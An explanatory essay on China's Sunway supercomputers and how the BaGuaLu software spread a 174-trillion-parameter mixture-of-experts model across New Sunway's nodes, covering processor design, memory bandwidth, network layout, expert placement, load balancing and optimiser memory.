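# Sunway supercomputers and the training of very large AI models on Chinese-designed processors

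## What are the Sunway supercomputers, and what does training a large model demand of one?

Sunway is a family of Chinese-designed processors and the supercomputers that use them. In April 2022 a team from Tsinghua University, Alibaba and several Chinese research institutes presented BaGuaLu, a system that they said could train an AI model with 174 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) on the newest Sunway machine. GPT-3, the best-known language model of the time, had 175 billion, about a thousandth as many. *Challenges and Measures for Efficient Training of Trillion-Parameter Pre-Trained Models*, a Chinese-language article by Ma, Zhai and colleagues, went further and reported that they had trained such a model. The claim reached the public through the South China Morning Post's *China supercomputer achieves global first with ‘brain-scale’ AI model*, which compared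 the parameters to the synapses of a human brain and put the machine on a par with Frontier, the American computer that had just taken first place in the world ranking. A member of the team confirmed to the newspaper that the presentation was genuine, but asked not to be named because the issue was sensitive. China apparently had a machine that used its own processors and was as fast as the best American one, but its operators had never entered it in the ranking.

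### TaihuLight and its successor

The National Research Center of Parallel Computer Engineering and Technology (NRCPC) builds the Sunway supercomputers. TaihuLight, introduced in 2016, made the line famous. *International HPC Activities*, by Jack Dongarra, one of the people behind the TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers, names the Shanghai High Performance IC Design Center as the designer of TaihuLight's chip. It lists the National Supercomputing Center in Wuxi, a city west of Shanghai, as the machine's host. Tsinghua University, the city of Wuxi and Jiangsu province run the centre together.

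TaihuLight was much faster than NRCPC's earlier BlueLight, which went into service at a centre in Jinan in 2011, used 16-core chips and reached a little under 1 PFLOPS (10^15 arithmetic operations per second). TaihuLight had 40,960 nodes (a node is one computer within the larger machine), each with a single 260-core SW26010 processor (Feldman, 2016, *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*). It scored 93 PFLOPS on the TOP500's test, nearly three times as much as the previous leader, and stayed first until June 2018. A year before its debut, the United States had cut several Chinese centres off from high-end Intel processors. Feldman thinks this pushed China to put more effort into its own chips, though TaihuLight was going to use Sunway chips anyway.

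BaGuaLu ran on TaihuLight's successor, which has no settled name. Its users call it "the new Sunway" or "the new-generation Sunway supercomputer", and journalists call it OceanLight or Oceanlite. Glenn Lockwood, who keeps public notes on large computers, lists it as "New Sunway". The processor's name also varies. Most papers call it the SW26010P or SW26010-Pro, but *TensorMD* (2023) calls a chip with the same 390 cores the SW39000.

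The solid information about New Sunway comes from scientists who ran programs on it and described the hardware in their papers. They agree that each node has one 390-core processor and 96 GB of memory, but they agree only roughly on the number of nodes. The largest run of the quantum-circuit simulation in *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (2021) used 107,520 processors, so the machine had at least that many nodes then. A graph-processing run in the 2022 programme of PPoPP, the conference where BaGuaLu appeared, used 103,912 processors. Yet *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025) gives the whole machine 102,400 nodes, fewer than the 2021 run used.

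Lockwood lists two other node counts, 107,136 and 107,250. The second is probably a typo in The Next Platform's *How China Made An Exascale Supercomputer Out Of Old 14 Nanometer Tech*, which also gives 107,520, the only count that matches its total of 41.93 million cores. My guess is that New Sunway uses the same 1,024-node cabinets as TaihuLight. If so, 107,520 nodes fill exactly 105 cabinets and 102,400 fill exactly 100, so perhaps the operators removed five cabinets or set them aside. Nobody has published a floor plan, and the gap is only about 5%, so "about 107,000 nodes" is precise enough.

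Almost everything else about the machine is inference or hearsay, including its location, which the evidence narrows only to Wuxi or Qingdao. Data Center Dynamics' *China may already have two exascale supercomputers* relayed an anonymous source who placed it at the Wuxi centre. But in 2018 the plan was to install it in Jinan, according to Feldman (2018), in *Prototypes of Chinas Exascale Supercomputers Point to Some New Realities*, and a marine science laboratory in Qingdao had helped to develop the prototype. An apparent reader comment under another article in The Next Platform places a finished Sunway machine in Qingdao. Lockwood used to list the location as Wuxi and now lists it as "(maybe) Qingdao". Knowing who uses the machine doesn't settle the question either, because the Wuxi, Qingdao and Jinan centres have formed a "Sunway alliance" to pool their computing power, as the Qingdao outlet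 观海新闻 (2023) reported.

New Sunway's speed is known a little more firmly. Data Center Dynamics' *More details slip out about China's two secret exascale supercomputers* reports that David Kahaner, who follows Asian computing for the Asian Technology Information Program, gave it a theoretical maximum of about 1.3 EFLOPS (1 EFLOPS is 10^18 operations per second) and a measured speed of 1.05 at a conference in November 2021. The measured speed was more than twice that of Japan's Fugaku, which then led the TOP500 with 0.44 EFLOPS, though Kahaner credited another unlisted Chinese machine, Tianhe-3, with 1.3. His theoretical figure for New Sunway is lower than the papers imply, since 107,520 processors at 13.8 trillion operations per second each come to 1.49 EFLOPS. Maybe the test used only part of the machine. There is no official score to check against because, according to Tom's Hardware's *China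 tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer, ending El Capitan's reign*, China stopped submitting its fastest systems around 2021, after the United States put the Wuxi centre, among others, on a trade blacklist. China has since returned to the list with a different machine, LineShine, but New Sunway is not among the five exascale systems (those above 1 EFLOPS) in TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026).

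### How to read a supercomputer's speed

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP. A machine's speed is measured in FLOPS, the number of these operations it does per second. Multiplying the speed by the running time in seconds gives the total FLOP, just as multiplying kilometres per hour by hours gives kilometres. TaihuLight, running at 93 PFLOPS for a day, does about 8 × 10^21 FLOP.

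You also need to know what kind of numbers it was working on. Computers store each number in a fixed number of bits, and more bits allow more digits. FP64 uses 64 bits to keep about 16 decimal digits, which most scientific simulation needs because small errors pile up over millions of steps. FP32 keeps about seven digits and FP16 about three, so FP16 stores one third as 0.33325. BF16, the other common 16-bit format, is less precise than FP16 but covers a far wider range, with a maximum of about 3 × 10^38 compared with 65,504 for FP16.

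AI training tolerates this imprecision well. Short numbers take up less memory and network bandwidth, and a chip can usually process more of them per second. Each New Sunway processor does 13.8 trillion operations per second in FP64 and 55.3 trillion in FP16, four times as many, though TaihuLight's chip was no faster in FP32 than in FP64. But some steps fail at low precision. Between 2,048 and 4,096, FP16 can represent only even numbers, so 2,048 + 1 gives 2,048. Training consists largely of adding very small corrections to existing parameters, and rounding can erase these corrections in the same way. The usual remedy is mixed precision, in which the machine does most of the arithmetic in 16 bits and keeps the running totals and other sensitive steps in 32 or 64.

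A supercomputer's peak speed is what one chip could do if every arithmetic unit were busy at every clock tick, multiplied by the number of chips. Its sustained speed is what a real program gets. TaihuLight's peak is 125 PFLOPS. It reached 93 PFLOPS, or 74% of peak, on HPL, the test that decides TOP500 rank. HPL solves a very large set of linear equations in FP64, and it tends to give high results because the processors can do a great deal of arithmetic on each piece of data they fetch. HPCG, a companion test closer to many scientific programs, requires far more data fetching relative to the arithmetic. TaihuLight reached 0.32 PFLOPS on HPCG, or 0.3% of peak, according to Dongarra. Two of the best scientific codes of 2016 sustained 30 to 40 PFLOPS on TaihuLight, about a quarter to a third of peak.

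Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a program achieves, and it is meaningful only if both speeds refer to the same number format. This matters when estimating AI capacity from the TOP500, because machines can run much faster at lower precision. The American machine El Capitan reaches 1.8 EFLOPS on ordinary HPL and 16.7 on HPL-MxP, a related test that allows lower precision. For New Sunway, TechPowerUp's *Chinese Exascale Sunway Supercomputer has Over 40 Million Cores* (2023) reported 5 EFLOPS in mixed precision, against a calculated FP16 peak of about 5.9. That utilisation is very high, but it is no reason to expect the same from training, which is harder on memory and the network than these tests are.

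### What training asks of the machine

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model predicts each next token, and the software measures how wrong the prediction was, then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change to reduce the error. Together, these proposed changes are called the gradient. The machine applies them and repeats the process with the next batch of text, perhaps hundreds of thousands of times.

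For a dense model, one in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, the cost of this follows a simple rule:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, each parameter multiplies a value and the result is added to a sum, which makes two operations. The backward pass takes about four, because the software has to calculate how the error depends on the parameters and how it depends on the values passed between layers, and each calculation takes about as much work as the forward pass. The rule leaves out some computation, notably the extra work of comparing tokens with one another in very long texts, but it is good enough for estimates.

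A dense model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 2 trillion tokens needs 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^12, or 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. A machine that sustains 1 EFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic would finish in about two weeks. A dense model with 174 trillion parameters needs about 10^15 FLOP per token, so the same machine would process fewer than a thousand tokens per second and take 66 years to train it on 2 trillion tokens.

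BaGuaLu's models are mixtures of experts (MoE), in which certain layers hold many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks one or a few of them for each token. If a layer has 64 experts of 1 billion parameters each and sends each token to one expert, it has 64 billion parameters but uses only 1 billion for any given token. It therefore needs about as much arithmetic per token as a dense layer of 1 billion parameters. The rule for estimating training computation still works if you count only the active parameters. The machine must still store all 64 billion, because the next token may need a different expert. An MoE model's total parameter count is therefore much more useful for estimating its memory needs than the amount of computation used to train it.

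Memory limits also force such a model to be split across many nodes. At two bytes each, 174 trillion parameters take up 348 terabytes, not counting gradients and other working data. Each New Sunway node has 96 GB of memory, so a single copy of the parameters needs more than 3,600 nodes.

How the nodes share the work determines what data they must exchange. In data parallelism, the simplest arrangement, every node holds a full copy of the model and works on different text. After each step, the nodes combine their gradients so that all the copies change in the same way. They do this with an operation called an all-reduce. If three nodes hold the values 2, 5 and 8, an all-reduce leaves all three with the sum, 15. This works fairly well on large machines because nodes can add up partial sums along the way, so each one sends only about twice the size of its own data, however many others take part.

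Data parallelism alone fails when the model doesn't fit into one node. The natural solution for an MoE model is to put different experts on different nodes and send each token to the nodes that hold its experts. A node working on a thousand tokens may need experts on hundreds of other nodes, while those nodes have tokens to send to it. This exchange, in which every node sends different data to every other node, is called an all-to-all. Each MoE layer needs one all-to-all to deliver the tokens to their experts and another to return the results, and two more during the backward pass. Because every message is different, nodes can't add messages together to reduce traffic. Four nodes form 12 pairs of sender and receiver, and the 96,000 nodes that BaGuaLu used would form more than nine billion if every node wrote to every other directly. On New Sunway, only nodes in the same group of 256, called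 a supernode, can communicate at full speed, so the network is worst at the all-to-all exchanges that an MoE model relies on most.

These demands also help explain why governments might one day agree to limit training compute. A large run needs thousands of processors and megawatts of electricity for weeks (TaihuLight drew about 15 megawatts on the HPL benchmark), and outsiders can measure these far more easily than they can inspect an algorithm. A limit set in FLOP would depend on knowing which machines exist and how fast they train in practice, but outsiders still don't know which city New Sunway is in.

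## How is the Sunway processor built, and what limits it in AI work?

Most machines that train large AI models pair ordinary processors with GPUs, separate chips originally designed for graphics that also suit AI arithmetic. A New Sunway node has no GPU. Its only processor is the SW26010-Pro, which has a few full-featured cores and several hundred very simple ones that do nearly all the arithmetic. The chip is fast for a general-purpose processor. Tom's Hardware's *China's secretive Sunway Pro CPU quadruples performance over its predecessor* puts its FP64 speed at 13.8 TFLOPS (1 TFLOPS is a trillion operations per second), compared with about 5.4 for a 96-core AMD server chip.

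### Six core groups

The chip has 390 cores, divided into six core groups. Each group has one management core, 64 compute cores in an 8 × 8 grid, and its own 16 GB of memory.

The management core can run an operating system, respond to interrupts and reorder its instructions when one stalls. A compute core can only run user programs. *The Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer* (Fu, Liao and colleagues, 2016) explains that the designers of the first SW26010 kept the compute cores simple to get as much arithmetic as possible out of the chip. According to *swCaffe* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2019), a paper on adapting deep-learning software to TaihuLight, the 64 compute cores in a group on that chip had a combined theoretical peak of 742 billion operations per second, compared with 11.6 billion for the management core. A program that ran only on the management cores would therefore leave more than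 98% of the machine's peak performance unused.

The compute cores also lack most of the usual caches, where hardware automatically keeps copies of recently used data close to the core. Each compute core on the SW26010-Pro instead has 256 KB of local memory, and the program must decide what to copy in, when to copy it and what to discard. *$2^{1296}$ Exponentially Complex Quantum Many-Body Simulation via Scalable Deep Learning Method* (2022) compares this memory to the shared memory of a GPU, which programmers also manage by hand.

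Programmers can set aside 32 or 128 KB of the local memory as an automatic cache (Zhu, Luo and colleagues, 2021, *Enabling and Scaling the HPCG Benchmark on the Newest Generation Sunway Supercomputer*). But when Duan, Li and colleagues moved a large climate model to New Sunway, they found that the compute cores don't fully keep their cached copies in agreement (2024, *Kilometer-Level Coupled Modeling Using 40 Million Cores*). If one core changes a value, another may go on using the old one, so the team's software had to clear the caches explicitly whenever the cores synchronised.

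### Two generations of the chip

The SW26010-Pro has the same basic layout as the SW26010 in TaihuLight, but more and faster cores. The peak speeds in this table for the newer chip come from the BaGuaLu paper.

| | SW26010 | SW26010-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Core groups | 4 | 6 |
| Cores | 260 | 390 |
| Clock speed of compute cores | 1.45 GHz | 2.25 GHz |
| FP64 peak | 3.06 TFLOPS | 14.03 TFLOPS |
| FP32 peak | about 3 TFLOPS | 14.03 TFLOPS |
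| FP16 and BF16 peak | no fast mode known | 55.30 TFLOPS |
| Local memory per compute core | 64 KB | 256 KB |
| Main memory | 32 GB DDR3 | 96 GB DDR4 |
| Theoretical memory bandwidth | 136 GB/s | 307 GB/s |

You can work out most of the newer chip's speeds from its design. Each compute core has a 512-bit vector unit, which applies one instruction to several numbers at once. The unit holds eight FP64 numbers and can multiply and add all eight in one clock tick, which counts as 16 operations. With 384 compute cores at 2.25 GHz, this comes to 13.8 TFLOPS. The BaGuaLu paper's figure of 14.03 probably includes the management cores, since six cores doing 16 operations per tick at 2.1 GHz would add the 0.2 TFLOPS difference. The same unit holds 32 FP16 numbers, which gives 64 operations per tick for each core and 55.30 TFLOPS for all 384.

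FP32 probably runs at about 14 TFLOPS, the same speed as FP64, rather than the 27.6 TFLOPS that this logic predicts and Tom's Hardware lists. The BaGuaLu paper gives FP32 and FP64 the same speed, and *Validating quantum-supremacy experiments with exact and fast tensor network contraction* (2022) also puts single precision at 14 TFLOPS. *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap*, whose program ran in single precision, gives two core groups a peak of 4.7 TFLOPS, or 14.1 for all six. I trust the lower figure more because it comes from people who programmed the machine, and the higher one may have been inferred from the width of the vector unit. The sensitive FP32 steps in mixed-precision AI training therefore run at about a quarter of the FP16 speed at best.

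The first SW26010 almost certainly had no fast 16-bit mode. Fu and colleagues give a single peak speed for the chip and mention no 16-bit arithmetic. Fang and colleagues found that it had no inherent support even for FP32, the usual format for deep learning at the time. Its instructions for passing data between cores worked only in double precision (FP64), so their software had to convert FP32 numbers to FP64 before sending them. Since the chip gained no speed from using 32-bit numbers instead of 64-bit ones, it is unlikely to have gained any from 16-bit ones. The newer chip's FP16 mode is therefore its largest improvement for AI. Peak speed per chip rose 4.5-fold in FP64, but about 18-fold when comparing the fastest format usable for training on each chip.

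### Getting data to the cores

The newer chip has 4.5 times the FP64 speed of the old one but only 2.25 times the memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between main memory and the chip. It uses DDR4, the ordinary memory of office servers, while GPUs for AI use much faster memory stacked next to the processor. In the climate model, some parts of the atmosphere code ran only six to nine times faster after Duan and colleagues moved them from one management core to 64 compute cores, because they were then using almost all the available memory bandwidth.

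Even the 307 GB/s is hard to get. The BaGuaLu team tried four ways of loading data and measured these speeds:

| Method | Measured speed | Share of theoretical bandwidth | Operations per byte needed to keep the chip busy in FP16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loads | 0.24 GB/s | 0.08% | 230,000 |
| DMA | 45.3 GB/s | 15% | 1,220 |
| DMA plus core-to-core transfer | 169.1 GB/s | 55% | 327 |
| The same, with requests rearranged | 240.2 GB/s | 78% | 230 |

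With plain loads, a compute core fetches one small item from main memory and waits for it to arrive before requesting the next. An ordinary cache would fetch the neighbouring items at the same time, but here every request incurs the full delay. At 0.24 GB/s, reading the node's 96 GB once would take almost seven minutes. The older chip had the same weakness. *MG3MConv* (2023) cites a standard bandwidth test in which plain loads reached 1.48 GB/s and DMA reached 22.6 GB/s.

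DMA, or direct memory access, copies a whole block from main memory to local memory in a single request, so the core waits only once per block. The blocks have to be large for this to be efficient. On the first SW26010, starting a transfer took hundreds of clock cycles, so Fang and colleagues recommended moving at least 2 KB per core. For data scattered at regular intervals, they recommended pieces of at least 256 bytes. Small or scattered pieces are probably why DMA alone reached only 15% of the theoretical bandwidth in BaGuaLu's test.

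Core-to-core transfer lets the cores in a group fetch long, continuous stretches of memory together, then pass each piece across the grid to whichever core needs it. If several cores need the same piece, only one has to fetch it. Published peak speeds for this exchange range from the 460 GB/s given by Duan and colleagues to more than 800 GB/s within one core group in *Lifetime-based Optimization for Simulating Quantum Circuits on a New Sunway Supercomputer* (2022). Both are well above the 51.2 GB/s that a group can get from its own main memory.

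The last gain came from changing the order of the requests. Memory chips open one row of data at a time, so accessing neighbouring addresses is much faster than repeatedly switching between rows. The final 240.2 GB/s is a thousand times the speed of plain loads and probably close to the practical limit. Zhu and colleagues sustained 73% of the theoretical bandwidth on a very different program after a long series of optimisations.

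### How much arithmetic each byte must support

At 240 GB/s, the chip has to do about 230 operations on every byte it loads to reach its FP16 peak:

55.30 × 10^12 operations per second ÷ 240 × 10^9 bytes per second ≈ 230 operations per byte

If a program does fewer operations per byte than this, memory bandwidth limits its speed. Adding two lists of FP16 numbers, for example, takes one operation for every six bytes moved (two numbers in, one out), so it can't exceed 40 billion operations per second, or 0.07% of peak.

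GPUs also need to do many operations per byte of memory traffic to reach their peak speed. Nvidia gives its H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022, a 16-bit peak of about 989 TFLOPS and a memory bandwidth of 3,350 GB/s, which works out at 295 operations per byte. The newer B200 needs about 280. The Sunway chip needs only 180 when calculated the same way, from theoretical bandwidth. Its balance between arithmetic and memory is therefore normal for AI, but it is slow at both. An H100 has about 18 times the arithmetic speed and 11 times the bandwidth. In FP64, however, the Sunway chip needs about 46 operations per byte and an H100 at most 20, which helps to explain why scientists complain so much about Sunway's memory.

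The HPCG benchmark is an extreme case because its main steps do only about 0.15 operations per byte. Zhu and colleagues raised this to 0.23 by merging two of the steps. They reached 5.91 PFLOPS, less than 0.4% of peak, on 108,960 nodes (slightly more than other papers report). They then solved the same problem outside the benchmark's rules, calculating the entries of a huge table as needed instead of reading them from memory. This raised the speed to 27.6 PFLOPS on the same hardware.

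Training suits the chip much better because it consists mostly of matrix multiplication, which uses each number many times. Multiplying two square matrices with *n* rows takes 2*n*³ operations. In FP16 the two matrices and their product occupy 6*n*² bytes, so the multiplication performs *n*/3 operations per byte, a ratio that rises with matrix size. The local memory of one compute core can hold matrices with *n* = 209, which gives about 70 operations per byte and is too few. Together, the 64 cores of a group can hold matrices with *n* = 1,672, which raises the ratio to 557.

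This only works if the cores share their data. On the first SW26010, Fang and colleagues had each of the 64 cores hold one piece of each matrix and calculate one piece of the product. To do this, a core needs every piece in its row of the first matrix and every piece in its column of the second. The cores broadcast these pieces to one another in eight steps, so each number has to be read from main memory only once. On the SW26010-Pro, any two cores in a group can exchange data, while the first chip allowed this only between cores in the same row or column.

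BaGuaLu's matrix multiplication reached 85.8% of the half-precision peak, or about 47 TFLOPS per chip. This excellent result is consistent with the 5 EFLOPS reported for the whole machine on HPL-MxP, which is about 84% of peak and also comes mostly from matrix multiplication. If a full training run reaches a much smaller share of peak, the extra time must go to steps that do little arithmetic per byte of data, such as updating parameters, or to waiting for other nodes.

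A mixture-of-experts model can also lose this efficiency inside the node. Each FP16 parameter takes two bytes and is used in two operations per token in the forward pass, so an expert that processes *b* tokens at a time does at most about *b* operations for each byte of parameters it loads. An expert with 1,000 tokens keeps the chip busy, but one with 20 would leave it idle more than 90% of the time, however good the multiplication code is.

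New Sunway's advantage for very large models is that it has a lot of memory relative to its speed. Each node has 96 GB for 55 TFLOPS, while an H100 has 80 GB for 989 TFLOPS, so the Sunway node has more than 20 times as much memory per TFLOPS. The machine is therefore far better at holding a very large model than at training one quickly.

### The network

New Sunway's network has two levels. The lower level links the nodes within each supernode at full speed. The upper level links the roughly 420 supernodes, but has only 3/16 of the bandwidth needed to do so at full speed. If all the nodes in a supernode send data to other supernodes at once, a transfer that would take one second within the supernode takes 5.3 seconds. New Sunway's predecessor, TaihuLight, had a similar layout but slightly more of the full bandwidth between supernodes, at one quarter.

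A machine like this saves a great deal of money on cables and switches, and its design hardly slows many scientific programs. In a simulation of air or water, each node mostly exchanges data with the nodes that handle neighbouring regions. HPCG communicates this way, with an occasional all-reduce, and Zhu and colleagues kept 95.5% of their single-node efficiency when they ran it on the full machine.

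An all-to-all exchange is the worst case for this network. When 96,000 nodes each send equal amounts of data to all the others, 99.7% of each node's data has to leave its supernode and pass through the narrow part of the network. This kind of exchange also slowed the climate model. When Duan and colleagues expanded the model from about half of the machine to nearly all of it, its speed fell from 59 simulated days per day to 34. They traced the problem mainly to an all-to-all in the software that links the atmosphere and the ocean, replaced it with direct messages between the processes, and eventually reached 222 simulated days per day. The communication software, rather than the cables, may have caused some of the slowdown. BaGuaLu had the same difficulty but couldn't use the same fix, because any token may need an expert on any node.

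## How did BaGuaLu spread one model over 96,000 nodes?

BaGuaLu is software that places a model's parameters on the nodes of New Sunway, moves tokens between those nodes and does the arithmetic. Ma and colleagues, who helped build it, list four main problems they had to solve: how to divide the work, how to store the data, which number formats to use and how to keep the load even.

Each node holds a full copy of the model's ordinary layers, so it can process its own batch of text independently until it reaches a mixture-of-experts layer, where it has to exchange tokens with other nodes. At the end of each training step, the nodes that hold the same parameters add up their gradients.

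Each training step needs little text. A thousand tokens at four bytes each take up 4 KB, so if every node processes a thousand tokens, the whole machine needs less than 400 MB. But all 96,000 nodes may try to read from the shared file system at the same moment, which would leave some of them waiting. Training programs usually avoid the wait by reading the next batch while the processor is still working on the current one.

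### MoDa: which nodes hold which experts

BaGuaLu combines expert parallelism, which puts different experts on different nodes, with data parallelism, which gives several nodes copies of the same expert. The team called this combination MoDa. The main remaining choice is which nodes should be close to each other on the network.

Take a toy machine with four supernodes of four nodes each, and a model whose experts fill four nodes. The machine can hold four copies of the model, and there are two obvious ways to lay them out:

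- **Experts within a supernode.** Each supernode holds one complete copy of the model. Tokens find every expert nearby, but to add up gradients, each node must contact nodes in the three other supernodes.
- **Experts across supernodes.** Each supernode holds four copies of the same quarter of the model. Gradients stay inside the supernode, but most tokens have to leave it to reach their experts.

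The time spent on communication depends on how much data each exchange moves. Let *A* be the data that a node sends in all-to-all exchanges of tokens during one step, and *R* the data that it sends in all-reduces of expert gradients. Let *B* be the full bandwidth within a supernode and *s* the fraction of it available between supernodes, which is 3/16 on New Sunway. Then:

experts within a supernode: time = *A* / *B* + *R* / (*sB*)

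experts across supernodes: time = *A* / (*sB*) + *R* / *B*

If the all-reduce moves 16 times as much data as the all-to-all, we can set *A* = 1, *R* = 16 and *B* = 1. With the experts within a supernode, the tokens take 1 unit of time and the gradients take 16 × 16/3, or about 85, for a total of about 86. With the experts across supernodes, the tokens take about 5.3 units and the gradients 16, for a total of about 21. The second layout is four times as fast, even though it sends the all-to-all, which suits this network least, over the slow links.

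Subtracting one formula from the other shows that the second layout is better whenever *R* is larger than *A*, however slow the upper network is. The exchange that moves more data should therefore get the fast links.

On New Sunway, gradients will often account for more traffic than tokens, because the nodes have a lot of memory but little speed. If a node holds a billion expert parameters and processes 1,000 tokens per step, its FP16 gradients take up 2 GB, and an all-reduce sends about twice that, or 4 GB. If each token is a list of 4,096 FP16 numbers, one exchange of tokens moves about 8 MB, and four exchanges in each of 24 layers move about 0.8 GB, a fifth of the gradient traffic. If the same node processed 10,000 tokens per step, the tokens would account for more traffic than the gradients, and the first layout would be better.

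In the team's test, MoDa reached 386 PFLOPS with the better mapping and 235 with the alternative. At a 2023 conference, Zheng Weimin, a Tsinghua professor and BaGuaLu co-author, described the advantage as "up to 1.6 times" (谢 and 张, 2023, *软硬件协同优化助力大模型应用*). The speedup is much smaller than the factor of four in the example because a training step also includes computation, which takes equally long in both layouts. If the example's traffic ratio applied to this test and the nodes never communicated and computed at the same time, computation would have taken about 80 units, and communication would have taken about a fifth of each step in the better layout and half in the worse one.

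The BaGuaLu paper gives one layout in its discussion of performance and the reverse in its passage on saving checkpoints. The checkpoint passage is probably a slip or a leftover from an earlier design, since by the paper's formulas, spreading the experts across supernodes is clearly better when gradients dominate. But anyone trying to reproduce the system from the paper would have to guess which layout it used.

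The largest models can't follow either layout perfectly. The 96,000 nodes make up 375 supernodes, while a model with 174 trillion parameters needs at least 3,600 nodes for its FP16 parameters alone. At least ten nodes in every supernode must therefore hold different experts, so each supernode can hold at most 25 copies of each expert. The ordinary layers are on all 96,000 nodes, which need the same gradients for them. The nodes can add up these gradients within each supernode first, then send only the totals over the slow links.

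Another way to relieve a slow network is to send tokens preferentially to experts on nearby nodes. In *TA-MoE*, Chen, Li and colleagues tried this on four GPUs in two computers. The exchange took 14.0 milliseconds when each GPU spread its data evenly, and 10.8 milliseconds when each sent half of its data to its neighbour and an eighth to each GPU in the other computer. They then added a training penalty that encourages the router to favour nearby experts in proportion to link bandwidth. BaGuaLu could gain little from this because its experts are spread across supernodes, so a node's neighbours mostly hold the same experts as the node itself.

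### SWIPE: giving every expert the same number of tokens

An unconstrained router usually sends many tokens to a few experts and hardly any to the rest. The BaGuaLu paper reports that some experts had a utilisation of only 30%. This imbalance slows the whole layer, which isn't finished until its busiest expert is.

For example, suppose four experts, each on its own node, receive 7, 3, 1 and 1 of 12 tokens. If each token takes one unit of time, the layer takes seven units instead of the three an even split would take, and the processors are idle for more than half of their combined time.

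The most common remedy is to penalise the router for being uneven. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, give the usual formula:

penalty = *N* × (*f*₁*p*₁ + *f*₂*p*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*p*ₙ)

*N* is the number of experts, *f* is the share of tokens an expert receives, and *p* is the average score the router gives it. With four experts, the penalty is 1 if they receive equal shares and equal scores, and 4 if one expert receives every token and the entire score. In the example above, it would be about 1.7, assuming the scores match the shares. Training adds a small multiple of this penalty to the prediction error, so the router learns to spread its tokens more evenly.

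A penalty doesn't guarantee an even split in any particular step, so many systems also limit the number of tokens per expert. In *Switch Transformers* (2021), a Google paper on MoE models with up to trillions of parameters, tokens that arrive at a full expert skip the layer and pass unchanged to the next. Experts with too few tokens process padding, which wastes time but doesn't harm the result.

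BaGuaLu's method, SWIPE, is stricter. It works roughly like this:

1. Assign each token to the expert with the highest router score.
2. Count the tokens assigned to each expert and compare the count with an equal share, which is the number of tokens divided by the number of experts.
3. Let each overfull expert keep its equal share, and move the surplus tokens to experts that still have room.

In the example, the equal share is three tokens. Four tokens move from the first expert, two to each of the experts that had only one. Every node now has the same amount of work, and the layer takes three units of time instead of seven. But a third of the tokens have gone to an expert that wasn't the router's first choice.

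Chen and colleagues say flatly that SWIPE, BaGuaLu's even redistribution, damages accuracy. This is an informed opinion from their survey of related work. They did not measure SWIPE's effect, and their experiments compared their own system with DeepSpeed-MoE, FastMoE and FasterMoE.

The appendices of *Switch Transformers* describe an experiment in which the Google team sent tokens from full experts to their second-choice experts, and repeated this until almost every token had a place. The team expected this to work better than letting the tokens skip the layer, but found no improvement. They suspected that once a model has learned to associate certain tokens with certain experts, breaking the association can make the model worse. If they are right, a token that SWIPE moves may benefit little from the layer, even though the machine does just as much arithmetic on it.

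Another of the Google team's experiments gives an idea of how large the damage could be. They compared always choosing the top-scoring expert with picking one at random, with better odds for experts with higher scores. Random picking raised the model's log perplexity, a measure of its prediction error, from 1.471 to 1.570, or about 10% higher perplexity, which is a substantial loss. Like random picking, SWIPE sends some tokens to experts that the router rated lower, but only when a token's first choice is full.

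There is also evidence that the router's preferences can be overridden without much harm, because a router can apparently do well with very crude information. *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models* (2021) reports an experiment in which the router saw only the current token, without the context that the model had already computed for it. Perplexity improved slightly, falling from 23.65 to 23.43 with 64 experts and from 23.52 to 23.26 with 128.

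But a router that uses only the token always gives the same word the same scores, so each expert can specialise in certain words. SWIPE's reassignments depend on the rest of the batch. A word may go to its preferred expert in one step but, if that expert is full in the next, to one that rarely processes such words. This seems a good reason to expect SWIPE to do more damage than the hashing results suggest.

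The size of the effect depends mostly on how many tokens SWIPE has to move, so it is small when the router already spreads tokens well and large when some experts would otherwise get only 30% of their share. Training with both a penalty and SWIPE might keep the number of moves low, since the penalty would do most of the balancing and SWIPE would only correct the remaining imbalance.

Chen and colleagues mention two methods, BASE Layer and expert choice routing, that also give each expert the same number of tokens, but through the design of the router. *A fast convergence algorithm based on binary integer programming* (2025) proposed a router that keeps an additional list of numbers and uses it to reorder the choice of experts so that the loads stay even. SWIPE is attractive because it is simple and guarantees even loads immediately, which matters a lot when one overloaded node can delay the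 other 95,999.

### ParO: sharing the optimiser's memory

Once the gradients are ready, the optimiser turns them into changes to the parameters. It needs a surprising amount of memory. Adam, the most widely used optimiser, keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. In mixed precision it usually also keeps an FP32 copy of the parameter itself, because FP16 would round away many of the small changes. The total per parameter is:

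| What the node stores | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|
| Parameter in FP16 | 2 |
| Gradient in FP16 | 2 |
| Parameter in FP32 | 4 |
| Two running averages in FP32 | 8 |
| Total | 16 |

The last three entries before the total are easy to forget when estimating memory from a model's parameter count. An expert with a billion parameters takes up 2 GB in FP16, but training it this way requires 16 GB.

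With ordinary data parallelism, every node that holds a copy of the expert also holds an identical copy of its optimiser state, the 12 bytes per parameter in FP32. BaGuaLu's ParO removes this redundancy by splitting the optimiser state among those nodes. If 16 nodes hold the expert, each updates one sixteenth of the expert's parameters and stores only that part of the state. The memory needed on each node falls from 16 GB to 4.75 GB. Microsoft's ZeRO had earlier introduced the same basic idea for GPUs.

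ParO needn't increase network traffic. An efficient all-reduce has two stages. First, each node receives the sum for one part of the gradient. Then the nodes exchange these sums until every node has all of them. With a split optimiser, the first stage stays the same. Each node then updates its own part of the parameters, and in the second stage the nodes exchange the new parameters instead of the summed gradients. Both are in FP16, so the amount of data is the same.

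Splitting the work also speeds up the update, which matters on a chip with so little memory bandwidth. To update a billion parameters, Adam has to read and write about 28 GB, which takes roughly 0.12 seconds at the 240 GB/s that BaGuaLu achieved. If 16 nodes share the work, each needs about 0.007 seconds.

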